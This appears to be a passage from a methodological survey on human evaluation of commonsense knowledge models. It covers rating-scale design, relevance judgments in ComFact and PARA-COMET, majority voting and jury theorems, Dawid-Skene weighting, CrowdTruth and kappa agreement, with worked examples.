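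The judges saw both kinds of use with the same phrase, "used for", and rated how often the statement was true. They accepted 82.3% of the object uses in ATOMIC-2020 and 96.3% of the corresponding facts in ConceptNet, a statistically significant difference. Hwang and colleagues think the unusual uses probably explain the difference. For example, a writer who says a popcorn bucket can be used as a hat has done what the task required, but a judge thinking of the bucket's normal use will call the statement farfetched.

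This explanation is convincing, but the study did not test it directly by reporting separate scores for usual and unusual uses. If it is right, much of the 14-point gap does not reflect the quality of the writers' work. A knowledge model trained on these facts also loses points for the resourceful uses it learns to suggest.

Asking about feasibility instead would create a different problem. A popcorn bucket *could* hold pencils, catch a leak, carry sand or prop open a door, and workers would have to accept nearly anything that fits inside it. A model could then score well with facts that nobody would need. Likelihood is the better test for a general reference work on what things are for, but it can be the wrong test for stories, because people in stories often improvise. Hank uses shopping bags in an unusual way to solve his shortage of paper, and a model that knew only their likely uses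 would not help much in understanding why he fetched them. Researchers could keep both kinds of knowledge by labelling unusual uses and asking workers whether an object "could be used for" them.

### Experiments with scales

Survey researchers have long known that a rating scale's design affects people's answers. *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, a 2026 paper, reviews some of the evidence. In one experiment, people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, although both versions had the same end labels. Continuous scales and scales with a few fixed points also tend to produce different ratings of the same thing, and neither type has proved consistently more reliable.

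*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports that annotators agreed more on a four-point scale than on a five-point one (0.69 against 0.58). The four-point scale has no middle option, so raters must choose a side. This gives some support to the even number of levels in ATOMIC-2020, but the annotators were rating certainty about moral dilemmas rather than the validity of facts, and better agreement does not mean that the answers were more accurate.

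*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) replaces fixed categories with a slider from 0 to 100, which 328 people recruited through Prolific used to rate how likely one everyday statement was, given another. A slider records the difference between "sometimes" and "nearly always" that a cut-off hides, and researchers can still apply a cut-off later. However, people do not all mean the same thing by 70, so the researchers gave participants a guide to dividing up the scale and five practice items with feedback, which brings back some of the categories.

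None of these experiments used generated commonsense facts, but a direct test would be cheap. Researchers could take 500 facts from one model and randomly assign workers to a yes/no question or the four-level scale. With three ratings per fact in each format, the test would need 3,000 ratings, a fifth of the number used to score GPT-3 in the ATOMIC-2020 study.

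## Judging whether a fact is relevant to a context

A true fact can be irrelevant to a story even when they share a subject. For ComFact, Gao and colleagues asked workers whether the fact that Christians celebrate Christmas was relevant to a film summary in which a man named Fred apologises to everyone he was rude to and the whole town has a merry Christmas. The workers judged the fact irrelevant, and readers don't need it to understand why Fred apologised.

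Context can also make a sensible fact wrong. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a story that begins with a high water bill, in which Ella walks around her property. She is much more likely to be looking for a leak than getting exercise or admiring the view, though either of those motives would be a good guess from the sentence about her walk alone.

A fact's relevance can depend on a later sentence. In one ComFact dialogue, a speaker says they are studying medicine and then mentions that they love making up stories. The fact that people write books because they want to tell stories is relevant to that second remark. It would not have been relevant if the speaker had gone on to talk about writing research papers.

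"Relevant" is also a vaguer word than "true", and researchers have not all asked workers the same thing.

### ComFact: two workers, up to three rounds

For ComFact, Gao and colleagues took statements from two collections of dialogues and two of stories. Each statement's context was the two statements before it and the two after. A program picked about 46 candidate facts per statement from ATOMIC-2020, partly by shared words and partly by similar meaning.

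Workers first judged only the heads of these facts, such as "family" or "PersonX misses home". Two workers saw the whole context and said whether the head was relevant to the middle statement. The researchers kept the head if at least one worker said yes. Otherwise, they treated every fact with that head as irrelevant and did not show those facts to anybody.

This step saved a lot of work, but workers rated the fact itself for only about 178,000 of ComFact's 293,000 relevance labels. The other 115,000 (39%) were inherited from rejected heads. Most of these inherited labels are probably right, though a head alone gives a worker little information, and in three of the four collections workers agreed less about heads than about whole facts.

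The remaining facts went through up to three rounds. In the first, two workers saw only the statement itself and called each fact always relevant, sometimes relevant or irrelevant. The second round added the two earlier statements, and the third added the two later ones. After each round, the two answers determined the fact's label and whether it went on to the next round:

| The two workers' answers | Label | Next step |
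|---|---|---|
| Both "always" | always relevant | stop |
| Both "sometimes", or one "always" and one "sometimes" | sometimes relevant | next round |
| One "always" or "sometimes", one "irrelevant" | at odds | next round |
| Both "irrelevant" | irrelevant | stop |

In the second and third rounds, workers who called a fact relevant also had to mark which of the surrounding statements made it relevant. This discourages careless acceptance, but it may also have made workers slightly more likely to reject facts, since "irrelevant" required no explanation.

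Workers were paid more when they had more to read. For most of the data, they earned $1.00 for 60 facts in the first round and $2.00 in the third, and for film summaries the third round paid $3.50. The average wage was about $25 an hour. At that rate, $1.00 for 60 facts works out to 2.4 seconds per fact. Workers rated several facts for each statement, so they did not have to reread it each time, but they still judged each fact quickly.

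In one story, Jamie spends her first night away at a friend's house. The statement to be explained is that she "was scared and missed her home and family". She then calls her mother and goes home to sleep in her own bed. One candidate fact was that a person who misses their parents must first be away from them. Both workers judged this fact always relevant after reading only the statement, so evaluation of that fact ended there.

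The fact that a family is located in a house took two rounds to classify. After the first pair of answers, it could still be either sometimes relevant or at odds. It was classed as always relevant once workers could read that Jamie was in somebody else's house. The third fact, that a person who feels homesick will take leave to go home, took three rounds. Nothing up to that point in the story shows that Jamie will leave, and the fact was classed as always relevant only when workers could read that she did. Workers rejected a fourth fact, that a person who misses home wants to watch a movie about home.

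### What early stopping can miss

Gao and colleagues stopped evaluating a fact once both workers said "always" or both said "irrelevant" because they found that more context rarely changed these judgments. This is a reasonable way to save money, but it mislabels the few facts whose judgments would have changed, and the later rounds are meant to prevent such errors.

If two workers see only the statement that Hank went to the kitchen and found shopping bags, they may well reject the fact that shopping bags are used for wrapping gifts. The procedure would then end one statement before he cuts the bags into sheets. Workers can also wrongly accept a fact. Two workers who read only that Ella walked around her property could both accept exercise as her motive, and nobody would then check that motive against the water bill.

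Of the roughly 51,500 facts labeled relevant, 71% got their final label from the statement alone, 14% after workers saw the earlier statements, and 15% after they saw the later ones. The last two shares are probably too low, because a fact that both workers rejected at first sight could not be counted in them. Even if only 5% of the 94,500 rejected facts would have become relevant with more context, that would add about 4,700 to the total, compared with the 7,600 found in the third round.

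### How many facts were relevant

The table gives the final labels as percentages of the facts that workers rated.

| Source of the contexts | Always relevant | Sometimes relevant | At odds | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSONA-CHAT (small talk) | 25 | 2 | 12 | 61 |
| MuTual (dialogues from English listening exams) | 33 | 6 | 24 | 37 |
| ROCStories (five-sentence stories) | 28 | 3 | 14 | 55 |
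| Film summaries | 18 | 5 | 23 | 54 |

Across the four sources, 29% of the rated facts were always or sometimes relevant. The figure drops to 18% if it includes the facts that the researchers discarded along with their heads. Neither figure is representative of stories in general, because Gao and colleagues chose the dialogues and stories with the most candidate facts for three of the sources, and for films they favoured family and children's stories and left out genres like fantasy.

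The program's matches by meaning did somewhat better than its matches by shared words. Once the irrelevant heads were removed, workers found 22–35% of the matches by meaning always relevant, depending on the source, compared with 17–32% of the matches by shared words. A match by meaning can connect "studying medicine" to a fact about going to college, although the two phrases share no words.

Facts labeled "at odds" outnumber those labeled "sometimes relevant" by at least four to one in every source. Workers told the researchers that they liked the middle answer because it let them express uncertainty. But when a fact was doubtful, usually one worker accepted it and the other rejected it. Some of these splits were surely mild, with one "sometimes" and one "irrelevant", but the label does not distinguish them from splits between "always" and "irrelevant".

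### Contested facts and the human score

Gao and colleagues also used ComFact to test how well programs recognise relevant facts. For this test, they merged "always" and "sometimes" into one class and left out the facts at odds, which have no right answer by the study's standard. To see how well people do, they asked crowd workers to judge three facts for each of 200 contexts from every source.

The workers' F1 scores ranged from 0.90 for film summaries to 0.95 for ROCStories, on a scale where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the percentage of the facts they called relevant that were labeled relevant with the percentage of the facts labeled relevant that they found.

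These scores overstate how easy it is to judge relevance. The test contains only facts that the first two workers labeled the same way, and a new worker will tend to find such facts easy too. On a fact the first two disagreed about, a new worker would match either label about half the time.

In MuTual, contested facts made up 13% of all candidates, including those the workers never saw. Putting them back with arbitrary labels would have lowered the workers' accuracy from 0.93 to about 0.88 and their F1 from 0.94 to about 0.89. The researchers also left out the contested facts when testing programs, so the omission does not obviously favour people.

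However, the mix of facts in the human sample may do so. For PERSONA-CHAT, workers matched 93.6% of the labels and had an F1 of 0.921. Both figures can be right only if at least 37% of the sampled facts were relevant, compared with 21% in the full test set. F1 tends to rise with the share of relevant facts even if the judges are no better. If the workers made as many false acceptances as false rejections, their F1 on the full set would have been about 0.87, still well above the best program's 0.72.

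### Leaving the word to the workers

For PARA-COMET, Gabriel and colleagues let workers decide for themselves what "relevant" meant. Each task showed a five-sentence story and five inferences about one of its sentences. The instructions called these inferences "conclusions" and asked workers to judge, as best they could, whether each one was relevant. Three workers judged each inference, and the majority vote decided the result.

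The workers were strict and generally rejected ambiguous inferences, even ones that might matter at some point in the story. They accepted only 34.29% of the inferences (607), even though the researchers had already used a language model to score how well each one fitted the story and kept only the top five.

The ComFact figure for ROCStories, which is also the source of the PARA-COMET stories, is similar. Workers judged 31% of the facts they rated to be always or sometimes relevant. The similarity could easily be a coincidence, because the two teams selected their candidate facts differently, and the ComFact workers had a middle answer and saw the story in stages.

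Workers were asked only one question, and the rejected examples suggest that they used it to reject anything that seemed wrong. In one story, the lines at a grocery store are very long, and workers rejected the inference that the narrator then feels relieved. In another, Chris realises that he rarely watches cable TV and calls to cancel it, and workers rejected the inference that he wanted to be a good customer. Both inferences are about the right event but are poor guesses, whereas the fact about Christians and Christmas is true but irrelevant. The 34.29% is therefore best read as the share of inferences that were both sensible and relevant.

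Gabriel and colleagues later evaluated their models' outputs on a five-point likelihood scale whose definitions also mention relevance. The examples below came with the instructions and are for the sentence "I really wanted a dog."

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | obviously true; restates the story | wanted a dog |
| 4 | generally true; follows from the story | needed to go to the pet store |
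| 3 | plausible, but slightly off-topic | needed to move to a new house |
| 2 | unrelated to the story | wanted a cat |
| 1 | contradictory or nonsensical | wanted "colorless green ideas" |

Inferences that repeat the story get the top score. They are the safest inferences, but they tell a reader nothing new. The inference about a trip to the pet store is more informative but gets a 4. A model could therefore raise its average score by copying phrases from the story, even though a knowledge model is meant to add information the story doesn't state.

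The average score and the acceptance rate (the share of inferences rated at least 3) also rank different versions of PARA-COMET first. For the version with the highest average (3.44), workers rated 31% of inferences "obviously true" and 74% at least a 3. For a version that also kept a memory of its own earlier inferences, the average was 3.42, and workers rated 29% "obviously true" and 77% at least a 3. The evaluation covered only 336 inferences, so these differences could well be due to chance.

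### When invalid means irrelevant

The DiffuCOMET study had separate questions for validity and relevance. In the instructions, Gao and colleagues defined a relevant fact as "valid and helpful in understanding the context". They automatically labelled every invalid fact as irrelevant.

The rule makes sense because a false statement rarely helps anyone understand a story. It also stops workers from accepting a fact just because it sounds familiar. For example, the instructions tell workers not to select the statement that a gift is used for making sheets of paper. Its words all come from Hank's story, but Hank makes the sheets out of shopping bags.

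As a result, a model's relevance score can never exceed its validity score, and a model that generates many invalid facts gets a low relevance score even if its valid facts suit the story well. This can make comparisons between models misleading. In the study, workers judged 74.80% of the facts that COMET generated by beam search to be valid and 42.81% to be relevant. For a version of COMET that chose words partly at random, the scores were 49.45% and 30.20%. The second version had a lower relevance score, but a larger share of its valid facts were relevant (about 61%, compared with 57%).

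The random version's relevance score is much lower than beam search's because more of its facts are invalid. Every relevant fact is also valid, so dividing the relevance score by the validity score gives the share of valid facts that were relevant. This share was 57% for beam search and 61% for the random version. Readers can do this division only when a study publishes both scores.

The rule also means that a fact wrongly judged invalid is counted as irrelevant too. If workers judged "shopping bags are used for wrapping gifts" to be invalid, it would be counted as irrelevant even though it explains what Hank is doing.

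Gao and colleagues reduced this risk with what they called a soft validity check. They asked workers to accept a statement if they could interpret it in any sensible way, and to reject it only if it made no sense or had a typo that hid its meaning. The validity scores are therefore not comparable with those from stricter questions.

### Recent studies mostly ask about plausibility

More recent studies have shown people inferences together with a story or dialogue, but several ask whether the inference is plausible. In *Social Story Frames*, Mire, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) had a language model predict how readers would respond to Reddit stories, such as what they would take the author's intention to be. Prolific participants saw each story with a description of the community and the conversation around it, and rated the predictions on a four-point scale. The researchers included a few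 predictions they knew were implausible and kept only the 278 participants who passed this check.

Raters judged the prediction plausible in at least 94% of the ratings, and very or somewhat likely in at least 78%. In *SocialNLI* (2025), Mechanical Turk workers rated 1,400 inferences about dialogues on a slider from "0% true" to "100% true", and the average was 86%. The researchers had expected high ratings because they had selected plausible inferences.

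If annotators can see the story, asking them whether a fact is plausible can catch errors like Ella's walk for exercise. It would not catch the fact about Christians and Christmas, which is as plausible in Fred's story as anywhere else. Plausibility ratings also do little to distinguish a good model from a better one when people find nearly every inference plausible. Relevance ratings would probably distinguish them more clearly, since most of the candidates in ComFact and PARA-COMET were irrelevant.

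*Commonsense on Demand* (2025) comes closer to measuring relevance. The researchers asked a language model to score, from 1 to 10, how helpful each generated commonsense statement was for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They showed the model the correct decision first.

People can agree closely about relevance when the task is narrow enough. For *Thinking Inertia* (2026), five annotators read text that language models had written before answering a question, and rated its relevance to the question from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.919, where 1 is perfect. But people judging relevance to a story, unlike those judging relevance to a question, have to work out for themselves what needs explaining.

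Giving people more context does not always make them agree more. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026), 16 Prolific workers rated how much sense odd sentences made, first without context and then with a scenario that a language model had written for the sentence. The correlation between two workers' ratings of the same item was weak (0.164) and almost identical with and without the scenario. In ComFact, workers still disagreed on 18% of the facts they rated after the third round, when both workers had seen all the context.

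## Combining several ratings by majority vote

Workers often disagree about a fact, so most researchers combine their ratings by majority vote. In the DiffuCOMET study, for example, Gao and colleagues asked three workers about each fact and adopted the answer that at least two of them gave. They had reason to ask three workers because the majority answer is usually right more often than a single worker's answer.

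Suppose that an odd number of workers, n, judge a fact, that each has the same probability p of being right, and that their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly k workers are right, and the sum runs over every k that makes a majority. If three workers are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.512 and exactly two with probability 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

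| One worker is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

If each worker is right 80% of the time, going from one worker to three raises accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, while going from three to five adds only 4.6 for the same extra cost. If workers are right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy.

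### Workers who make the same mistakes

The formula is the basis of Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, state its two assumptions. Each voter must be more likely than not to be right, whichever answer is true. Given the true answer, one voter's answer must also carry no information about another's. If both assumptions hold, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. *Jury theorems* calls this the infallibility thesis, to distinguish it from the weaker claim that larger groups do better than smaller ones.

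Preventing workers from copying one another does not make their errors independent, because they all read the same sentence and a misleading one can mislead most of them. For example, if one hasty worker accepts the CKBP v1 fact that going to the nurse gives a person a headache, the next may well do the same.

Suppose 80 of 100 facts are straightforward, and each worker judges these correctly 95% of the time. The other 20 are so misleading that each worker gets them right only 20% of the time. A single worker is right 80% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right only 81.5% of the time, and a majority of five 81.1%. As more workers are added, accuracy falls towards 80%, because the majority becomes almost certain to be right about the straightforward facts and wrong about the misleading ones.

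Dietrich and List prove a general version of this for juries. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, more jurors looking at the same hair will not help. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is 80% in the example above.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, mention such shared errors in a project where annotators marking names in texts tended to miss the same hard-to-spot ones. Researchers who suspect a phrase is misleading would do better to reword it than to hire more workers, or they could show each worker a different paraphrase so that no single wording misleads everyone.

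The theorem also assumes that every fact has a right answer, which is doubtful when people really differ about what is common sense.

### The counting rule changes the score

A study can also report the percentage of favourable ratings without combining them into a verdict on each fact. Bosselut and colleagues did this for COMET, with five ratings per tail, while the ATOMIC-2020 study counted one verdict per fact.

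The two methods can give quite different scores for the same facts. Suppose that each of a model's facts has a 60% chance of getting the answer "valid" from any worker:

| Counting rule | Model's score |
|---|---|
| Share of all votes | 60.0% |
| Majority of three | 64.8% |
| Majority of five | 68.3% |
| At least four of five accept; all other facts count as invalid | 33.7% |
| At least four of five agree either way; all other facts are left out | 79.5% |

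A majority vote also changes the gap between models' scores. If 55% of individual votes accept one model's facts and 65% accept another's, a majority vote among three raters accepts 57.5% and 71.8% of the facts, so the gap grows from 10 points to 14. If the individual shares are 80% and 90%, the majority vote accepts 89.6% and 97.2%, so the gap shrinks to less than 8 points.

This table can't be used to convert a published vote share into an acceptance rate, because real facts are not all equally doubtful. If workers were unanimous about every fact, the two scores would be equal. COMET's 77.5% for single facts could correspond to a majority acceptance rate anywhere from about 63% to 100%. The rate would be about 63% if every accepted fact got all five votes and every rejected fact still got two. Comparing COMET's 77.5% with the 84.5% that its successor COMET (BART) scored by majority verdict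 is therefore risky, and the studies also differ in other ways. Only the individual ratings would show how much of the gap comes from the counting rule.

### Requiring four votes out of five

Fang and colleagues wanted reliable labels for the CKBP v1 benchmark, so they required more than a bare majority. They had five workers rate each of 60,000 sampled candidate facts and kept only the facts that at least four workers agreed to accept or reject. This left 31,731 facts (53%), about half of them plausible.

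Fang and colleagues give no breakdown of the missing 28,269 facts, but they mention no other filter, so these facts presumably split the workers three to two. A calculation supports this explanation. If every worker were independently right 68% of the time, at least four of five would agree on 52.7% of the facts, compared with the published 52.9%. Among those facts, two workers picked at random would give the same answer 71.3% of the time, compared with the published 71.5%.

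In this simple model, a plain majority of five would be correct for about 81% of all facts, while the labels that pass the filter would be correct 93% of the time. The 68% is not a measurement of the workers' accuracy, since real facts vary in difficulty and real errors are not fully independent. But the model gives an idea of what the filter can achieve, and of what it discards, which was about 141,000 ratings of facts that never entered the benchmark.

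Requiring four votes works better than a plain majority when wrong labels do more harm than missing ones, as in a set of examples for testing or training a critic. It is a poor way to score a knowledge model, because leaving out the facts workers disagree on makes a mostly good model look better than it is, as the last row of the table shows. It also excludes the borderline facts on which two good models may differ most.

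### Ties and opt-outs

An odd number of workers prevents ties only if every worker picks one of the same two answers. If one worker accepts a fact, one rejects it and one opts out, there is no majority. Researchers can treat the opt-out as a rejection, or ignore it and be left with a tie. Paying for one more rating is usually better than either, because it costs little and favours neither answer.

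Published rules for breaking ties vary. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, accepted an answer if at least half of the workers chose it, so a tie counted as a yes. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) describes a protocol that combines the answers of several language models and breaks ties by alphabetical order. Under that rule, every tie would become a rejection if the labels were "valid" and "invalid", but an acceptance if they were "accept" and "reject".

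The rule for counting ties matters most with an even number of workers. If four workers rate each fact and each worker has a 60% chance of accepting it, 34.6% of the facts end in a tie. The model's acceptance rate is 82.1% if ties count as valid and 47.5% if they do not.

Scales with more than two levels cause ties too. Suppose three workers answer "always/often", "sometimes/likely" and "farfetched/never". No answer has a majority, but two of the three workers accept the fact. Researchers who want to decide whether a fact is valid should therefore merge the levels into "accept" and "reject" before counting the votes.

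### Correcting for workers' errors

The calculations so far assume workers are equally accurate on valid and invalid facts. In practice, they may be better at recognising a true fact than at rejecting a false one that sounds reasonable. If each worker accepts 90% of valid facts and 30% of invalid ones, and their errors are independent, a majority of three accepts 97.2% of the valid facts and 21.6% of the invalid ones.

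For a model with 75% valid facts, the expected score is 0.75 × 97.2% + 0.25 × 21.6% = 78.3%. For a model with 50% valid facts, it is 59.4%.

| | Share of votes | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 75% valid facts | 75.0% | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| Model with 50% valid facts | 60.0% | 59.4% | 57.7% |
| Gap (true gap: 25 points) | 15.0 | 18.9 | 20.7 |

The better model's vote share happens to be exactly right, because workers reject as many of its valid facts as they accept invalid ones. The measured gap between the models is too small under every rule, though voting brings it closer to the true gap.

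Researchers can undo the distortion if they know the error rates. Let a be the percentage of valid facts that the procedure accepts and b the percentage of invalid facts that it accepts, both written as fractions. A model with a true proportion v of valid facts will then have the expected score S, and solving for v gives the correction:

$$S = a\,v + b\,(1-v) \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad v = \frac{S-b}{a-b}$$

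For the first model, (0.783 − 0.216) / (0.972 − 0.216) gives 0.75, and for the second, (0.594 − 0.216) / 0.756 gives 0.50. The formula fails if a equals b, because workers then accept valid and invalid facts at the same rate, so their votes can't distinguish the two.

To estimate a and b, researchers can mix in facts whose validity they already know, for example from expert labels. Ideally, three workers rate each one, just as they do the other facts, and the researchers count how many the majority accepts. The estimates then include the effect of shared misreadings, so the correction does not require the workers' errors to be independent.

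Small mistakes in the workers' estimated error rates change the estimated share of valid facts. If workers accepted 20% of invalid facts rather than 30%, a score of 78.3% would correspond to 78.2% valid facts instead of 75%. With only 100 known invalid facts, an estimated acceptance rate of 30% has a margin of error of ±9 percentage points. The error rates may also differ between models, since a fluent model's invalid facts are probably harder to reject than a less fluent model's. In that case, each model needs its own set of facts whose validity is known.

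Majority voting is worth the cost when each fact needs a trustworthy label of its own. If researchers need only a model's score and know the error rates well, they may not need a vote. With a budget of 15,000 ratings, they could collect three ratings for each of 5,000 facts or one rating for each of 15,000. In the example above, the corrected score for the first model would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points with three ratings per fact and 1.2 with one.

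### Giving accurate workers more weight

The probability that a majority label is right depends on how accurate the individual workers are. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) notes that the share of votes for a label can be used to estimate this probability, which gives 67% for a two-to-one vote. But if half of all facts are valid and workers are independently right 80% of the time, a fact with two acceptances and one rejection is 80% likely to be valid. If the worker who rejected it is much more reliable than the other two, the fact is probably invalid.

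Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate such differences without knowing any of the right answers. They had patient records in mind, where doctors' notes on the same patient may conflict. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyse a simplified version in which each worker has a single accuracy. Applied to commonsense facts, it works as follows:

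1. Give each fact a provisional probability of being valid, such as the share of workers who accepted it.
2. Estimate each worker's accuracy by comparing their answers with these probabilities.
3. Recalculate the probability for each fact, giving more weight to the accurate workers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

If $x_{ij}$ is 1 when worker i accepts fact j and 0 otherwise, $y_j$ is the current probability that fact j is valid, and m is the number of facts the worker has rated, steps 2 and 3 are

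$$p_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\left[x_{ij}\,y_j + (1-x_{ij})(1-y_j)\right], \qquad \frac{y_j}{1-y_j} = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{2x_{ij}-1}$$

For example, suppose two workers with an estimated accuracy of 60% accept a fact and one with 90% rejects it. The two acceptances each multiply the odds by 1.5, and the rejection divides them by 9. The odds that the fact is valid are then 0.25 to 1, a probability of 20%, although the majority accepted it. An estimated accuracy of exactly 0 or 100% would never change in later rounds, so Gao and Zhou keep the estimates slightly inside those limits.

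The full method estimates separate error rates for each true answer and how common each answer is. Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case in which two of three annotators choose category 1, but the probability of category 1 is only 0.11, partly because the third annotator is the most accurate and partly because only 20% of items belong to category 1. If both categories were equally common, the probability would be 0.34.

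A worker who accepts 90% of facts, whether or not they are valid, has no influence on the result. A worker who is always wrong is still useful, because the method in effect reverses their answers. The method fails if too many workers are always wrong, because it then cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Dawid and Skene's method has the clearest advantage over majority vote when many raters click at random. Gao and Zhou prove this for a large crowd in which a few experts are always right and everybody else guesses. If the number of experts grows more slowly than the square root of the crowd's size, majority vote eventually does no better than guessing at random, while the error of Dawid and Skene's method still falls exponentially.

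Dawid and Skene's method may have some benefit over majority vote in small groups too. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports an experiment with simulated votes from groups of three, five or seven workers. One type of classifier scored 1.2 to 1.8 F1 points higher when trained on labels combined by the method than on majority labels. Because the votes were simulated, the experiment does not show that real workers' errors fit the method's assumptions.

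Gao and Zhou also describe a case in which majority voting does better than weighting the workers. Half of the workers are right 80% of the time on one type of item and guess on the other, while the other half have the opposite strengths. If most facts are about social life and a few are about tools, the weighting method gives most weight to the workers who know about social life, even on the facts about tools, where they are only guessing. Majority voting gives the workers who know about tools equal weight.

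Like majority voting, this method is vulnerable to shared mistakes. It would even give more weight to ratings from workers who all rely on the same chatbot, because their agreement raises their estimated accuracy.

The method also needs enough ratings from each worker. If the 173 workers in the ATOMIC-2020 pool had shared the 15,000 ratings of one model equally, each would have rated about 87 facts. Even if the right answers were known, an accuracy of 80% estimated from 87 facts would have a margin of error of more than 8 percentage points. *AGORA* (2026), which deals with combining the scores of several language models, notes that having to estimate error rates adds to the method's error when samples are small. It also shows that the method's assumptions fail when quality is a matter of degree, as it arguably is for facts that are "sometimes" true.

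*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes two other methods, which make different assumptions. GLAD estimates both the difficulty of each item and the ability of each annotator, while MACE assumes that annotators either give the true answer or produce noise. GLAD seems better suited to commonsense facts, which differ in difficulty, and MACE to crowds in which many annotators answer at random.

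A plain majority is a sensible default for a small pool of workers who have passed a test, because they differ less in accuracy and weighting them helps less. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd* cites earlier studies in which majority voting outperformed both GLAD and Dawid and Skene's method when there were 10 to 20 fairly good annotators. In an unscreened crowd, Dawid and Skene's method is worth trying if most workers have rated at least a few hundred facts.

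### Accepting an answer with fewer votes

Dumitrache and colleagues based CrowdTruth on the idea that ambiguous items, as well as poor work, can cause disagreement. They first remove workers who constantly disagree with the others. They then score each possible answer by dividing its vote count by the square root of the sum of all the answers' squared vote counts. An answer counts as correct if its score exceeds a chosen threshold.

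In one example, ten workers describe a sound with keywords. Five write "animal", three "dog barking", two "walking", one "echo" and one "loud". "Animal" scores 0.79 and "dog barking" 0.47. A majority vote would accept only "animal", although "dog barking" is more informative and may well be right.

When a question has only two answers, valid and invalid, the CrowdTruth score depends only on the share of votes. A fact accepted by three of five workers scores 0.83, and one accepted by two scores 0.55. Apart from removing bad workers, using CrowdTruth on such a question amounts to choosing how many votes a fact needs to be accepted.

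Dumitrache and colleagues compared CrowdTruth with majority voting on four tasks. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that were accepted.

| Task | Workers per item | CrowdTruth: precision / recall / F1 | Majority: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical relations in sentences | 15 | 0.86 / 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.92 / 0.78 / 0.85 |
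| Events mentioned in tweets | 7 | 0.97 / 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 0.89 / 0.93 |
| Words for events in news | 15 | 0.98 / 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.38 / 0.54 |

CrowdTruth also did much better on the fourth task, describing sounds. The majority rule was slightly more precise on the three tasks in the table but missed more correct answers, especially on the news task.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards CrowdTruth. Dumitrache and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for CrowdTruth on each task and reported the one with the best F1, while the majority rule stayed at half the votes. One of them also relabelled each case where the crowd and the experts disagreed, so the reference labels came partly from their own judgments. When they used only the experts' labels as the reference, the two methods essentially tied on the medical task. CrowdTruth kept its lead on the news and sound tasks.

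Its advantage there probably comes from letting workers highlight words in a news sentence freely, since somebody who did not highlight a word may have overlooked it. The same can happen when workers tick the valid facts in a generated list, as they did for COMET's beam search. For such lists, accepting a fact with less than half the votes may be better than requiring a majority. When each worker has to answer yes or no about every fact, a "no" is usually deliberate, so there is less reason to lower the threshold.

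The experiments also suggest that three workers may be too few for some tasks. CrowdTruth's F1 levelled off at about five workers for tweets, eight for medical relations and ten for news, and it was still rising at ten for sounds. Collecting eight ratings instead of three for each of 5,000 facts would add 25,000 ratings. At $15 an hour and ten seconds per rating, that would cost about $1,040 before platform fees.

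## Measuring agreement between workers

When several workers rate each fact, researchers can check how often they agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of pairs of ratings of the same fact that match. It is easy to understand, but unlike kappa, it doesn't correct for agreement by chance. Two workers who rate facts by tossing coins agree on half of them on average, and two who each accept 90% of facts at random agree on 82%.

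### Kappa by hand

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. If they agree on a share $p_o$ of the facts, and the first accepts a share $p_1$ and the second $p_2$, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the raters kept their acceptance rates but answered independently of each other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

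Fleiss's kappa allows more than two raters, and they need not be the same people for every fact, which suits crowdsourcing. Suppose there are N facts with n ratings each, and $n_{ij}$ workers give answer j to fact i. Then

$$P_i=\frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)},\qquad \bar P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i P_i,\qquad P_e=\sum_j q_j^2,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\bar P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

$P_i$ is the share of pairs of workers who agree about fact i, and $q_j$ is the share of all ratings that give answer j. The ratings below are invented.

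| Fact | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (wrapping paper, used for, wrap gifts) | valid | valid | valid | 3 of 3 |
| (buys gifts for his family, is before, wraps gifts) | valid | valid | valid | 3 of 3 |
| (shopping bag, used for, wrap gifts) | valid | invalid | invalid | 1 of 3 |
| (paper, capable of, be published at a conference) | valid | valid | invalid | 1 of 3 |
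| (gift, used for, cooking) | invalid | invalid | invalid | 3 of 3 |
| (gift, used for, making sheets of paper) | invalid | invalid | invalid | 3 of 3 |

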